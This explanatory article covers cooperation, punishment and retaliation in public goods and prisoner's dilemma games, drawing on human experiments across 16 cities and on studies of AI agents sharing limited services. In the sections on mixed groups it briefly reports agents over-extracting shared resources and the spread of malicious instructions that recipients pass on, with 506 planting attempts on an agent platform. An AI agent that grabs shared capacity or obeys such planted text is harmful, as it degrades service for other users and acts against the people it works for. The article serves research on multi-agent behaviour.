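# Cooperation, punishment and retaliation in groups that mix different AI models and humans

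## What are cooperation, defection, punishment and retaliation in a mixed group?

An AI agent is a language model set up to take actions, such as buying things, sending requests or writing and running code, usually for one person or company. Agents built on different models increasingly share services with one another and with people who use those services directly. Research on how such groups behave takes its games and most of its vocabulary from experimental economics. That field has long studied the same problem among people, who all benefit from a shared resource but each have a reason to contribute too little to it.

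*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical case. Many AI assistants, each working for a different user, call the same online service, which can handle only a limited number of requests at a time. An assistant that sends more requests gets more done for its user, but if too many do this, the service slows down for everyone. The assistants cannot identify one another or negotiate, and they act too quickly for their users to approve each request. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes a starker case, in which a team of agents shares a pool of credit for such a service that refills once a day. No agent gains by saving credit, so the pool runs out early and every agent's task stalls, even those of agents that used little.

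Economists call this a social dilemma because each member gains by not cooperating, yet all do better if all cooperate. Cooperation here means holding back, though in other settings it means contributing. Defection means benefiting oneself at the group's expense.

Services of this kind do run short of capacity. Willis and colleagues point to AI crawlers, programs that collect training data, which knocked some small code-hosting sites offline. According to Neowin's *GitHub pivots to 'Availability First' as AI agent surge triggers reliability crisis* (2026), the code-hosting company GitHub began a plan in October 2025 to expand its capacity tenfold, and by February it had decided to prepare for thirty times its scale. In August, Campbell's *GitHub says commits have doubled in the last four months* (2026) linked a recent outage to a new traffic peak (commits are saved changes to code). None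 of this proves that any agent took more than its share, since growth alone can swamp a server, but once a service is near its limit, taking more leaves less for other users.

### The two games

In each round of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. With the usual payoffs, they get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting earns a player more points in that round whatever the other does (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), but if both defect for this reason, each gets 1 point when they could have had 3.

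Repeating the game can make cooperation the better choice. Suppose one player cooperates first and then copies the other's last move. Over ten rounds, a partner who always cooperates with this copycat earns 30 points, while one who always defects earns 5 points in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 14. The copycat is a simple conditional cooperator, a player who cooperates if enough others do. Two copycats cooperate with each other until noise, a fixed chance that an intended move comes out as its opposite, causes a slip. They then take turns defecting, and each averages 2.5 points a round until another slip either restores cooperation or leaves both defecting.

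The public goods game puts the same conflict to a group. The numbers here are those of Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, who ran the game with students in 16 cities. Four members receive 20 tokens each, and each decides how many to pay into a common project. Every token in the project returns 0.4 tokens to each of the four members, whoever paid it in. A member who contributes *c* tokens therefore earns

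20 − *c* + 0.4 × (the sum of all four contributions).

If all four members contribute everything, the project holds 80 tokens and each member earns 32. If nobody contributes, each keeps 20. If one member defects and the other three contribute everything, the defector, usually called a free rider in this game, keeps 20 tokens and receives 0.4 × 60 = 24 from the project, for a total of 44. The three contributors earn 24 each.

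Each token a player contributes returns 0.4 tokens to that player and 1.6 to the group as a whole. A player who keeps all 20 tokens therefore ends up with 12 more than by contributing them, whatever the others do. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), which sets this game for AI agents, gives the general condition that the multiplier on the pot must be greater than 1 and smaller than the number of players. Within that range, each player earns the most by contributing nothing, although the group earns the most when everyone contributes everything.

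### Adding punishment

In half of their experiments, Herrmann and colleagues added a second stage to each round. Members saw what the others had contributed and could then assign each of them up to ten deduction points. Each point cost the punisher 1 token and took 3 from the target.

The lone free rider is Ana, and the contributors are Ben, Carla and Dev. If each contributor assigns Ana 2 points, she loses 18 tokens and finishes with 26, less than the 32 she would have had by contributing. Ben, Carla and Dev pay 2 tokens each and finish with 22. This is prosocial punishment, which means paying to reduce the earnings of someone who contributed less than oneself.

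Dev could earn more by leaving the punishment to Ben and Carla. He would keep his 24 tokens, while they would have 22 each. A cooperator who leaves the cost of punishing to others is called a second-order free rider. With only four points against her, Ana would lose 12 tokens and end up with 32, the same as if she had contributed. Dev's refusal to punish would therefore be enough to make free riding costless again, unless Ben and Carla each paid for a third point.

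| What the four members do | Free rider earns | Contributors earn | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All contribute 20 tokens | – | 32 each | 128 |
| Nobody contributes | 20 each | – | 80 |
| One free rides, no punishment | 44 | 24 each | 116 |
| One free rides, three punish with 2 points each | 26 | 22 each | 92 |
| One free rides, two punish with 2 points each | 32 | 22, 22 and 24 | 100 |

Punishment destroys tokens. As the last column shows, the group ends up with 24 fewer tokens when all three punish Ana than when none of them do. Punishing can bring a gain in tokens only through its effect on later rounds. If Ana contributes from the next round on, each of the others earns 32 tokens a round instead of 24 and immediately recovers the 2 tokens spent on punishing her, while the group as a whole needs two rounds to break even. A member who cares only about tokens therefore has no reason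 to punish in the last round.

### Punishment or retaliation?

Players can use deduction points against anyone, not only free riders. Suppose that in the second round all four members contribute 20 tokens, and Ana then pays 2 tokens to take 6 from Ben. This is antisocial punishment, which means paying to reduce the earnings of someone who contributed as much as oneself or more. If Ana does this because she thinks Ben punished her in the first round, it is also retaliation, which means harming someone in response to harm received, whether or not that person had broken a norm. Players in this experiment never learned who had punished them, so Ana has to guess. The guess is not hard because, as Herrmann and colleagues observe, contributors are the members most likely to punish a free rider.

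In another version of the example, which differs by one number, Ana contributes 20 tokens in the second round and Ben only 5, and she again takes 6 tokens from him. By the definition above, this is prosocial punishment, and someone who sees only this round will conclude that Ana is upholding a norm against low contributions. Someone who also saw Ben take 6 tokens from Ana in the first round cannot rule out revenge. The two labels can overlap because whether punishment is prosocial or antisocial depends on the two contributions in the present round, while whether an act is retaliation depends on who harmed whom before.

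A single act may stay ambiguous even with the full history, but a pattern can show over many acts. Herrmann and colleagues asked whether people punished more after receiving more punishment in the previous round, with both parties' contributions held constant. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) applies a similar test to AI agents, correlating the punishment an agent received in one round with the punishment it dealt in the next. A plain correlation is the weaker test because everybody in a quarrelsome group receives and deals a lot of punishment, whatever the reason.

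The prisoner's dilemma has no punishment stage, so players can hit back only by defecting. A defection can therefore be greed, payback or, in games with noise, an accident, and only the earlier rounds help to tell which.

### How a language model plays

Reid and colleagues describe an agent as a language model inside a loop. The model plans and picks an action, and the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result to the model as new input. This loop is short in a game experiment. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) uses a program called FAIRGAME, which writes a separate prompt for each of three agents. Each prompt contains the rules, worked examples of the payoffs, the current round number and a full record of everyone's actions. After each agent chooses, the program computes the payoffs and adds them to the record for the next round.

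Points and tokens in such a game are usually only text, and nobody pays the model for them. The model remembers only the earlier rounds that the software includes in its prompt, so the experimenter decides how much history it can react to. If the prompt never mentions past punishment, the model cannot retaliate for it. When comparing experiments, an absence of retaliation can therefore come from the set-up as easily as from the model.

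Willis and colleagues instead described the game to a model once, asked it for a strategy in plain words, and then had the same model turn the strategy into a short computer program. The programs played the 20 rounds without any further calls to the model. This makes groups of hundreds of agents practical, and a developer can read a program before anyone uses it. The drawback is that the agents can only choose whether to contribute, and they learn how many others contributed but not which ones.

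Under those rules an agent can still hit back, but only at the whole group. One program, written by Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite under the instruction to be "benevolent", contributes in the first round and continues as long as the number of opponents who contributed in the previous round is at least half the group's size. Otherwise it stops and enters a state that the code labels "Punitive", from which it has a 50% chance of returning to contributing each round. When it stops, members who kept contributing lose as much as the free riders do.

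### Three ways to mix a group

"Mixed" can mean several things, and the experiments differ in which of them they test.

A group's AI members may run on different models. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) gives the example of a hospital ward where monitors, infusion pumps and ventilators from different manufacturers share one wireless channel. In the paper's model of such cases, each device must decide at every moment whether to try for access, without knowing the channel's capacity or how many other devices there are.

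Members may also run on the same model with different instructions. Willis and colleagues asked each of their three models to write programs with "Collective" strategies, using words such as "altruistic" and "prosocial", and programs with "Selfish" ones. They then tested every program against every possible course of play by three opponents over seven rounds. In the public goods game, the Collective programs by Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 contributed 68% of the time on average, and its Selfish programs 8%. For Gemini, the figures were 39% and 14%. The instructions therefore made a large difference, but models given the same instruction still behaved differently. All three models were small, cheap ones on a low reasoning setting, so the exact percentages are not a reliable guide to how stronger models would behave.

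Finally, people may play alongside AI agents. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, formed 24 such groups for a game in which everyone picks one of two roads and a crowded road takes longer. One line-up had 15 agents and 5 people. In the shared online service, by contrast, people are mostly the agents' users and make no moves themselves.

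Real groups will often be mixed in all three respects at once. Distinguishing the three is still useful because a user can rewrite an instruction in a minute, only a developer can retrain a model, and neither remedy works on people.

### Three ways for defection to spread

Defection can spread because members react to what others do. Take a group of four in which Ana never contributes. Ben contributes as long as all three others did so in the last round, Carla needs two others and Dev needs one. In round one, Ben, Carla and Dev all contribute. Ben sees that only two others contributed, so he stops in round two. Carla then sees only Dev contributing and stops in round three, and Dev sees nobody else contributing and stops in round four. One free rider has led the other three to stop, although none of them wanted to exploit anyone. AI agents can behave in similar ways. Willis and colleagues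 found that Gemini's Collective programs resembled Ben's rule, while those of Claude and of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini were closer to Dev's. Reid and colleagues warn of the same reaction over shared resources, where agents that observe over-extraction may start to extract more themselves.

Members can also adopt one another's ideas or habits. AI agents read a lot of text written by other agents, and a rule or an excuse in that text can guide their own behaviour. The clearest cases so far are deliberate attacks. Reid and colleagues describe malicious instructions that make each recipient pass them on, and cite a count of 506 attempts, successful or not, to plant instructions within 72 hours on Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents. Bad habits can spread through the same channel without anyone planning an attack.

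The remaining route needs no change in any agent. Owners compare results and replace the agents that earn less. This is selection by success, in which types that earn more stay or get copied and the rest disappear. In the public goods example, an owner who sees Ana with 44 tokens and Ben with 24 will want an agent like Ana's, even though agents like hers earn only 20 each in a group made up entirely of them. Biologists and game theorists speak of invasion when a rare type grows in a population because it earns more than the residents. Whether an invasion succeeds depends on, among other things, who plays with whom and for how long. Willis and colleagues model the process with users who tend to copy the AI model and the instruction of peers who earn more. Reid and colleagues expect much the same between companies, where others will soon extract more than an organisation that sets its agents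 to hold back.

An observer can tell these routes apart by moving an agent to a new group. An agent that was only reacting should cooperate again once it is among cooperators, whereas one that has adopted a habit will keep it for as long as the text stays in its memory or instructions. If owners have been replacing agents, each agent behaves as it always did, and only the group's membership has changed. The routes call for different remedies, and a remedy for one may worsen another. Making agents slower to react to a defector would keep Ben, Carla and Dev contributing for longer, but they would earn 24 tokens a round while Ana earns 44, and their agents would be replaced if owners copy the highest earner.

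## Why does punishment support cooperation in some human societies and not in others?

Punishing Ana could solve this problem, but the punisher has to pay tokens to do it. If all four players care only about tokens, none of them will punish, so Ana has no reason to contribute. Standard economic theory therefore predicts that nobody will punish or contribute in any round. But people in some places do punish free riders, and contributions rise sharply. In other places they punish contributors too, and the punishment stage achieves little or nothing.

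### The Zurich experiments

Fehr and Gächter (2000), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, tested the prediction on 112 students at the University of Zurich. The contribution stage matched Ana's game, but punishment was priced differently. Each point cut the target's earnings by 10%, and the punisher paid from 1 token for one point to 30 tokens for ten. Every student played ten rounds with punishment and ten without. Some stayed in one group of four throughout. Others got new partners at random each round, so a punisher had almost no chance of benefiting later from a free rider's improved behaviour.

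The longer working paper, Fehr and Gächter (1999), reports these average contributions, in tokens out of 20:

| | Fixed groups | Reshuffled groups |
|---|---|---|
| All rounds, without punishment | 7.5 | 3.7 |
| All rounds, with punishment | 17.0 | 11.5 |
| Last round, without punishment | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| Last round, with punishment | 18.2 | 12.3 |

In fixed groups, 82.5% of the students contributed all 20 tokens in the last round with punishment, while 53% of the same students contributed nothing in the last round without it. Contributions jumped as soon as the experimenters introduced the punishment stage and dropped as soon as they removed it, so the threat alone had an effect. Actual punishment also raised contributions. Students in fixed groups who received punishment points after contributing fewer than 20 tokens raised their contribution in the next round in 89% of cases, by an average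 of 4.6 tokens.

The prospect of earning more tokens later cannot fully explain why students paid to punish, because they also punished in the last round and in extra sessions where nobody met the same person twice. Fehr and Gächter think the reason is anger. They asked 33 other students to imagine contributing 16 tokens while two group members contributed 14 and 18 and a fourth only 2. The median anger at the fourth member was 6 on a seven-point scale. It fell to 4 when the first three had contributed only 3, 5 and 7. These answers to a hypothetical question show that free riding makes people angry, but not that anger makes them punish.

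In round one, groups earned roughly 40% less with the punishment stage than without it. Fixed groups earned more with punishment from round four, but reshuffled groups did not until round nine. By round ten, the gains were about 20% for fixed groups and 10% for reshuffled groups. A shorter experiment would have made punishment seem to lower earnings. Later work supports the general finding that groups with sanctions can do better. *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited* (2023), with 1,008 participants in seven laboratories, replicated an earlier result in which groups whose members could reward cooperators and punish defectors outgrew and outperformed groups without these options.

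A few Zurich students punished people who had contributed more than average, which Fehr and Gächter discussed in a footnote. This behaviour turned out to matter most for explaining why other cities got different results.

### The same game in 16 cities

Herrmann and colleagues ran their version of the game with 1,120 undergraduates, who were similar in age and class background and played for real money. Each group of four anonymous players stayed together for ten rounds with punishment and ten without. The table gives the average contribution in each city.

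| City | Without punishment | With punishment | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 | +8.7 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 | +6.2 |
| St. Gallen | 10.1 | 16.7 | +6.6 |
| Zurich | 9.3 | 16.2 | +6.9 |
| Nottingham | 6.9 | 15.0 | +8.1 |
| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 | +6.8 |
| Bonn | 9.2 | 14.5 | +5.3 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 | +9.2 |
| Chengdu | 8.0 | 13.9 | +5.9 |
| Minsk | 10.5 | 12.9 | +2.4 |
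| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 | +2.0 |
| Dnipropetrovsk (now Dnipro) | 10.6 | 10.9 | +0.3 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 | −0.1 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 | +1.7 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 | −0.7 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 | −0.7 |

Students in Muscat contributed slightly more than students in Boston when nobody could punish, but Boston's students contributed almost twice as much as Muscat's when punishment was allowed. Melbourne's students contributed the least without punishment and nearly tripled their contributions with it. So differences in generosity alone don't explain which cities are at the top of the table.

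Punishment raised contributions in 11 of the 16 participant pools, with at least weak statistical significance, and made no significant difference in the other five. Comparable experiments in the United States and Western Europe had always found an increase, so the five null results were new. Punishment still affected the trend nearly everywhere. Contributions fell over the ten rounds in almost every city without punishment, but held steady or rose in every city with it. In Athens, they stayed very low even with punishment.

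The cities differed little in how harshly people punished free riders, and those differences were at the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.059). The cities differed mainly in antisocial punishment, which was rarest in Boston, Melbourne and Nottingham and heaviest in Muscat, Athens and Riyadh. In some pools it was as harsh as the punishment of free riders. Pools with more antisocial punishment tended to have lower average contributions (rank correlation −0.90 across the 16 pools).

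### Why it matters who else gets punished

Go back to Ana, who gains 12 tokens by free riding if nobody punishes her and loses 3 for each deduction point. If she receives *f* points when she free rides and *c* points when she contributes, free riding gains her

12 − 3 × (*f* − *c*) tokens.

| Points if she free rides | Points if she contributes | Earnings from free riding | Earnings from contributing | Gain from free riding |
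|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 44 | 32 | 12 |
| 6 | 0 | 26 | 32 | −6 |
| 6 | 2 | 26 | 26 | 0 |
| 6 | 6 | 26 | 14 | 12 |

Only the difference between *f* and *c* affects her choice. If a group punishes everybody equally, she has the same reason to free ride as she would if it punished nobody, and the punishment leaves everyone poorer.

In Boston the difference was large. Students there spent an average of 2.74 tokens punishing each member who contributed at least 11 tokens less than they did. A free rider facing three such punishers would lose about 25 tokens, twice the maximum gain from free riding, and there was very little antisocial punishment to offset this.

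Free riders' reactions to punishment are consistent with self-interested calculation. Herrmann and colleagues estimated how much people who had contributed less than their group's average raised their contributions for each punishment point they received. The increase was smaller in participant pools with more antisocial punishment (a correlation of −0.87). Shame may also play a part, since other experiments found that even sanctions that cost the target nothing can raise contributions. Students may feel less ashamed of a low contribution in some places than in others, and the game cannot separate the effects of shame from those of calculation.

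Part of the gap in contributions between Boston and Athens existed before anyone had experienced punishment, so the correlation of −0.90 does not mean that antisocial punishment caused nearly all of it. The pools that later punished contributors most had already contributed less in the first round of the punishment game (a correlation of −0.78). A comparison of 273 individual groups, with first-round contributions held constant, is more convincing. Each additional point of average antisocial punishment was associated with 2.2 fewer tokens contributed per member in the remaining rounds. Comparing only groups from the same city reduced this to 1.3 tokens, still a substantial effect.

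*People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* (2024) describes an experiment in which the researchers set the share of cooperators. More cooperation led to more antisocial punishment, whereas cities with more cooperation had less of it. This makes it less likely that low contributions alone explain the heavy antisocial punishment in Athens or Muscat. However, the participants played a prisoner's dilemma in pairs, and people in larger groups may react differently.

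Whether punishment counts as "antisocial" also depends on the punisher's own contribution. A student who contributes 5 tokens and punishes one who contributed 8 counts as an antisocial punisher, although both kept most of their money. Andrews (2024), in *Who punishes?*, reanalysed the data from the 16 cities using absolute contributions. Each extra token a player contributed generally reduced the punishment that player received by 0.05 to 0.10 tokens, and in no city did contributing more attract more punishment. The exceptions were Riyadh and Muscat, where there was no significant relationship in either direction. People in these two cities therefore failed to treat the most generous players clearly better than the rest, rather than singling them out for punishment, and by the formula above that is enough to keep punishment from supporting cooperation.

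Andrews also found that free riders often punished other free riders. In many of the cities, contributors were no more likely to punish than people who contributed little, so the people who contribute and the people who punish are not always the same.

### Why would anyone punish a contributor?

The best-supported motive for antisocial punishment is revenge. In Herrmann and colleagues' test, people who had received more punishment in one round dealt out more antisocial punishment in the next. The effect was highly significant when all participant pools were combined, but when each pool was tested separately, it was highly significant in seven, weakly significant in two and not significant in the other seven.

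Players who want revenge in this game have to guess who punished them, so they may punish the wrong person. Zurich students had already given revenge as a reason for punishing in a questionnaire after the experiment, and Fehr and Gächter called it "blind revenge". They also reported that free riders punished contributors pre-emptively, because they expected contributors to punish them.

If revenge explains the differences between societies, those differences should shrink when people play only once and have nothing to avenge. Weber, Beranek and colleagues (2021), in *The Behavioural Mechanisms of Voluntary Cooperation in WEIRD and Non-WEIRD Societies*, ran single-round games in the United States, Britain, Morocco and Turkey ("WEIRD" stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic). They had expected more antisocial punishment in Morocco and Turkey but found similar levels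 in all four countries. This is good evidence for the revenge explanation, but it is not conclusive, because they also cite earlier single-round experiments in which Russians punished contributors and Swiss participants hardly ever did.

Some people will harm a partner who has done nothing to them. *Exploring the Motivations for Punishment* (2016) used a two-player game in which one player could steal from the other. American participants very rarely punished a partner who had not stolen. Indian participants did so about ten times as often, and they punished thieves and non-thieves at much the same rate unless the theft had left them poorer than their partner. One possible motive for punishing a partner who has not stolen is a desire to come out ahead. In Herrmann and colleagues' game, each punishment point puts the punisher 2 tokens further ahead of the target, so a player who cares about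 rank has a reason to punish anyone, including contributors.

Herrmann and colleagues also suggest that low contributors may resent a "do-gooder" who makes them look bad. If so, they should punish the most generous players most heavily. In most pools, however, antisocial punishment was lighter the more its target had contributed. This better fits a friendlier explanation, that the punisher wants a fairly good contributor to become a very good one. But Andrews found that people contributing 1 to 9 tokens were more willing than those contributing 10 to 19 to punish someone who had contributed all 20. Their motive could be resentment or revenge, and the contribution figures alone don't show which.

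Conformity is a weaker explanation. If people punished anyone who departed from the majority, a lone contributor would be punished in a selfish group but not in a cooperative one. The 2024 experiment with pairs found the opposite. Distrust of outsiders is harder to assess. All the players were strangers, and people used to cooperating within close-knit networks may have seen the others as outsiders and felt that punishment from them called for retaliation. Antisocial punishment was heavier in countries that score as more collectivist on a standard psychological index. But these countries differ in many other respects, and nobody asked the students whom they regarded as outsiders.

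Punishment seems to support cooperation less well when players are confused about what it meant. *The cost of noise* (2022) reports online public goods games in which the outcome of punishment was partly random. Players spent more on punishing, but antisocial punishment also rose, and the extra spending did not increase cooperation.

*The social benefits of “anti-social” punishment* argues that punishing cooperators can help sustain cooperation when conditional cooperators punish people who cooperate unconditionally. Someone who contributes no matter what others do gives free riders no reason to change. Evolutionary models also offer explanations of antisocial punishment that rely only on differences in payoff between strategies, not on motives.

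### When the target can hit back

Raihani and Bshary (2019) point out in their review *Punishment* that most experiments in which punishment raises cooperation give the target no direct way to retaliate. Fehr and Gächter kept punishers anonymous, as did Herrmann and colleagues. Outside the laboratory, people often know who punished them and may well retaliate.

*Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games* (Nikiforakis, 2004) reports an experiment at Royal Holloway, near London, that added a third stage to the Zurich game. Players learned how many punishment points each of the others had given them, and could then pay to punish those who had punished them. Each round ended after this stage, and players got new identification numbers every round, which kept quarrels from carrying over into the next one.

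In the reshuffled groups, players punished back after 25% of the 136 punishments. Just over half of these counter-punishments used the same number of points as the original, and about one in eight used more. Contributions were higher than without any punishment in two of the three sessions (6.8 tokens against 4.0, and 5.8 against 3.2) and lower in the third (2.5 against 3.6). Nikiforakis reported overall averages of 3.8 with punishment and 3.6 without, an increase of 5%, but the average of his session figures with punishment is 5.0, an increase of about 40%. In Zurich's reshuffled groups, contributions were three times as high with punishment as without, and they had reached 12.3 tokens by the last round, while those in Nikiforakis's groups had declined to 3.1.

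The samples were small, with twelve students in each session, and one session with four determined free riders lowered the average considerably. The published version, Nikiforakis (2008), also found that cooperators became less willing to punish, cooperation broke down, and groups earned less than they would have without any punishment. Three quarters of the punishments in the 2004 sessions drew no retaliation, so fear of retaliation probably caused much of the damage by deterring people from punishing.

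According to Raihani and Bshary, another counter-punishment study, by Denant-Boemont, Masclet and Noussair (2007), found that punishment got defectors to cooperate in early rounds but not in later ones. Most of these experiments lasted only ten rounds. Engelmann and Nikiforakis note that when players have many ways to punish, evolutionary models give little support to the hope that longer play would let groups settle their feuds.

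These results make Boston's success look more fragile, because contributors there punished anonymously. In a group where free riders know who punished them, people might become less willing to punish, even if they would never punish a contributor unprovoked.

### Civic norms and the rule of law

Herrmann and colleagues used two national indicators to try to explain the differences. The first measures norms of civic cooperation, based on World Values Survey questions about how justifiable people think tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging are. Stronger condemnation indicates stronger norms. The second is an index of the rule of law, which covers areas including the courts, the police, contract enforcement and crime.

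Students from countries with weaker civic norms punished contributors more harshly and free riders more mildly. Students from countries with a weaker rule of law also punished contributors more harshly, but the rule of law was not significantly associated with how harshly they punished free riders. Both indicators were still associated with the punishment of contributors when included in the same regression.

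A plausible explanation is that where people regard fare dodging as wrong, a free rider who receives deduction points understands why, and nobody has grounds to punish a contributor. People may also be less used to taking revenge themselves where courts and police work. If this is right, private punishment works best where the law already works well, which makes it a poor substitute for law.

The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the significance tests suggest. Zurich and St. Gallen are both in Switzerland, so the 16 pools come from only 15 countries, and each national indicator can take at most 15 different values. The regressions nevertheless treat each group of four as an independent observation, about 280 in all. Adding another hundred students in Athens would make the estimates look more precise without providing any new information about countries. Antisocial punishment also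 varied with many other national indicators, including individualism, and data from so few countries are unlikely to establish which of them matter and which are merely correlated with the others.

Another difficulty is that the indicators describe whole countries, while the players were undergraduates in one city. Using similar students everywhere was a good way to keep differences such as age and wealth from distorting the comparison between countries, but it leaves open how other people would have played.

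A meta-analysis covering 18 societies (Balliet and Van Lange, 2013) gives the general idea some support. As Raihani and Bshary summarise it, the possibility of punishment raised cooperation more in wealthier, high-trust societies than in poorer, low-trust ones. The meta-analysis also found signs that experiments in which punishment raises cooperation are more likely to be published.

Trust may affect cooperation mainly through what people expect of one another. In the four countries that Weber and colleagues compared, Americans and Britons contributed more than Moroccans and Turks, both with and without punishment. Willingness to cooperate was similar, in that most people in all four countries would contribute if others did. But Americans and Britons expected others to contribute more, and they were more likely to expect free riders to be punished. In the World Values Survey, 5% of Britons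 and 6% of Americans believed that most people were trying to take advantage of them, compared with 13% of Turks and 20% of Moroccans. People who contribute only if others do will behave much like free riders when they expect little from others, and if enough people start with low expectations, those expectations prove correct.

Weber and colleagues' result and the 16-city study are compatible if societies start with different expectations and repeated play then widens the difference. Some low contributors who are punished take revenge on contributors, which makes contributing even less attractive. Nobody has yet tracked expectations, punishment and revenge together over repeated rounds in enough countries to test this explanation.

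### How much depends on the rules of the game?

Punishment can still work in a society with heavy antisocial punishment if the rules are different. *Antisocial punishment in two social dilemmas* (Fatas and Mateu, 2015) reports experiments in Southern Europe, where earlier studies had found a lot of antisocial punishment. In the usual game, it did the same damage as before. In a second version, where the group's outcome depended on its lowest contribution, participants punished less, contributions rose substantially, and groups ended up better off. One likely reason is that a free rider in this version lowers the value of everyone's contribution, including anything they contribute themselves, so low contributors have less to gain by staying low.

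The same population can also produce very different results when the rules change. In *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) recruited 7,100 people online and ran 360 versions of the game, half with punishment and half without. They varied 14 features at once, including group size, number of rounds, the cost of punishment and whether players could chat. Punishment raised average contributions from 73% to 80% of what players had.

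Punishment did not raise average earnings. Alsobay and colleagues measured earnings on a scale where 0 is what a group earns if nobody contributes and 1 is what it earns if everybody contributes everything. In the first wave of games, punishment lowered the average from 0.71 to 0.63. In a second wave, which repeated each of 40 new versions 8 to 12 times, the average fell from 0.72 to 0.68, a difference just short of statistical significance. The effect varied widely in the second wave, where punishment raised earnings from 0.63 to 0.81 in the best case and cut them from 0.72 to 0.40 in the worst.

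Whether players could communicate was the strongest predictor of punishment's effect. When Alsobay and colleagues scrambled the information on whether players could chat, their statistical model's prediction error rose by 60%, more than three times the increase from scrambling any other feature. Longer games made punishment more effective only if players could talk. The ratio of the damage done by punishment to its cost, which many earlier experiments had varied, made almost no difference. None of the 553 people who tried to forecast the results, including 53 academics, did better than the model.

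Herrmann and colleagues gave every group the same rules, so the rules alone cannot explain the differences between cities. But the comparison may depend on those rules, which allowed no chat and only ten rounds. With chat, groups might have talked their way out of a cycle of revenge. Otto (2026), summarising cross-national experiments, attributes the variation in behaviour mainly to cultural background. Alsobay and colleagues cite recent evidence that the design of an experiment may matter more than who takes part in it. Their own participants all came from similar online panels, so they could not compare the two influences directly. Testing whether chat has the same effect in different cities would require running something like their range of games in Athens and Muscat as well as Boston.

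## When can defectors take over a cooperative population?

The students stayed in these experiments however little they earned, but owners may replace AI agents that earn little. When agents are selected this way, cooperation survives only if cooperators earn at least as much as the defectors who appear among them. Evolutionary game theory, which biologists first developed to explain why fighting animals hold back, gives exact conditions for this. The conditions depend heavily on who meets whom, for how long, and who can punish.

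### The invasion condition

In a large population, suppose almost everyone (the residents) follows one strategy and a few newcomers follow another. If members meet at random, nearly every partner is a resident, so the newcomers spread if they earn more against residents than residents earn against one another. If these payoffs are equal, the outcome depends on the few meetings with newcomers, and the newcomers spread if they earn more against each other than residents earn against newcomers.

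In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, defectors spread through a cooperative population because a defector earns 5 against a cooperator, while cooperators earn 3 from each other. A lone cooperator cannot spread among defectors in the same way, because it earns 0 against them while they earn 1 from each other.

The invasion condition covers only the start. For what happens once the newcomers are no longer rare, the standard tool is the replicator equation, which García and Traulsen (2025), in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, write as

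d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *x*ᵢ (*f*ᵢ − *f̄*).

Here *x*ᵢ is the share of the population that follows strategy *i*, *f*ᵢ is what its followers earn on average, and *f̄* is the average for the whole population. A strategy spreads if its followers earn more than average, and it spreads faster the larger their advantage is and the more followers there are to copy. The equation treats the population as infinitely large, so chance has no effect, and a strategy that has disappeared never returns.

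### How many reciprocators does it take?

In a repeated version of the game, each pair has a 0.9 chance of playing another round after every round, so the average game lasts 10 rounds. Some members play the copycat strategy, which game theorists call tit-for-tat, and the others always defect.

| | Earns against tit-for-tat | Earns against a permanent defector |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 9 |
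| Permanent defector | 14 | 10 |

A lone defector in a tit-for-tat population earns 14 points while the residents earn 30, so the invasion fails. A lone tit-for-tat player among defectors also fails, earning 9 points while the defectors earn 10. If tit-for-tat players make up a share *x* of the population, they earn 30*x* + 9(1 − *x*) on average and defectors earn 14*x* + 10(1 − *x*). The difference is 17*x* − 1, so tit-for-tat players do better once they exceed 1/17 of the population, or about 6%, and die out below that. Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues (2004) call this share the invasion barrier in *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations*.

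Defectors can take over a tit-for-tat population only if they make up more than 94% of the total. This is because a tit-for-tat player scores only 1 point less than a defector would when it meets a defector, but 16 points more when it meets another tit-for-tat player.

All this rests on the length of the game. With an average of *n* rounds, the barrier for these payoffs is 1/(2*n* − 3).

| Chance of another round | Average number of rounds | Share of tit-for-tat players needed |
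|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 50% |
| 0.75 | 4 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 6% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.5% |

When games last an average of two rounds or fewer, no share of tit-for-tat players is large enough for them to out-earn permanent defectors. People also seem to respond to the chance of another round. *Statistical physics of human cooperation* (Perc, Jordan and colleagues, 2017) compares that chance in many repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments with the chance at which tit-for-tat and permanent defection would earn the same in an even mix (0.6 for the payoffs used here). People cooperated more often in the first round the further the actual chance was above this break-even level.

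Reciprocity also requires players to recognise a partner they have met before. AI assistants on a shared online service cannot tell one another apart, so they are in effect playing single rounds with strangers, and defectors win under those conditions.

### When luck matters

Real populations are finite, so a strategy that earns less on average can still spread by luck. Nowak and colleagues model this with the Moran process. At each step, one member is copied, with probability proportional to its success, and the copy replaces a member picked at random, so the population stays the same size. Eventually only one type is left. A single newcomer that is neither better nor worse than the others takes over a population of *N* with probability 1/*N*. Selection helps a type if its probability of taking over is higher than this, and hinders it if the probability is lower.

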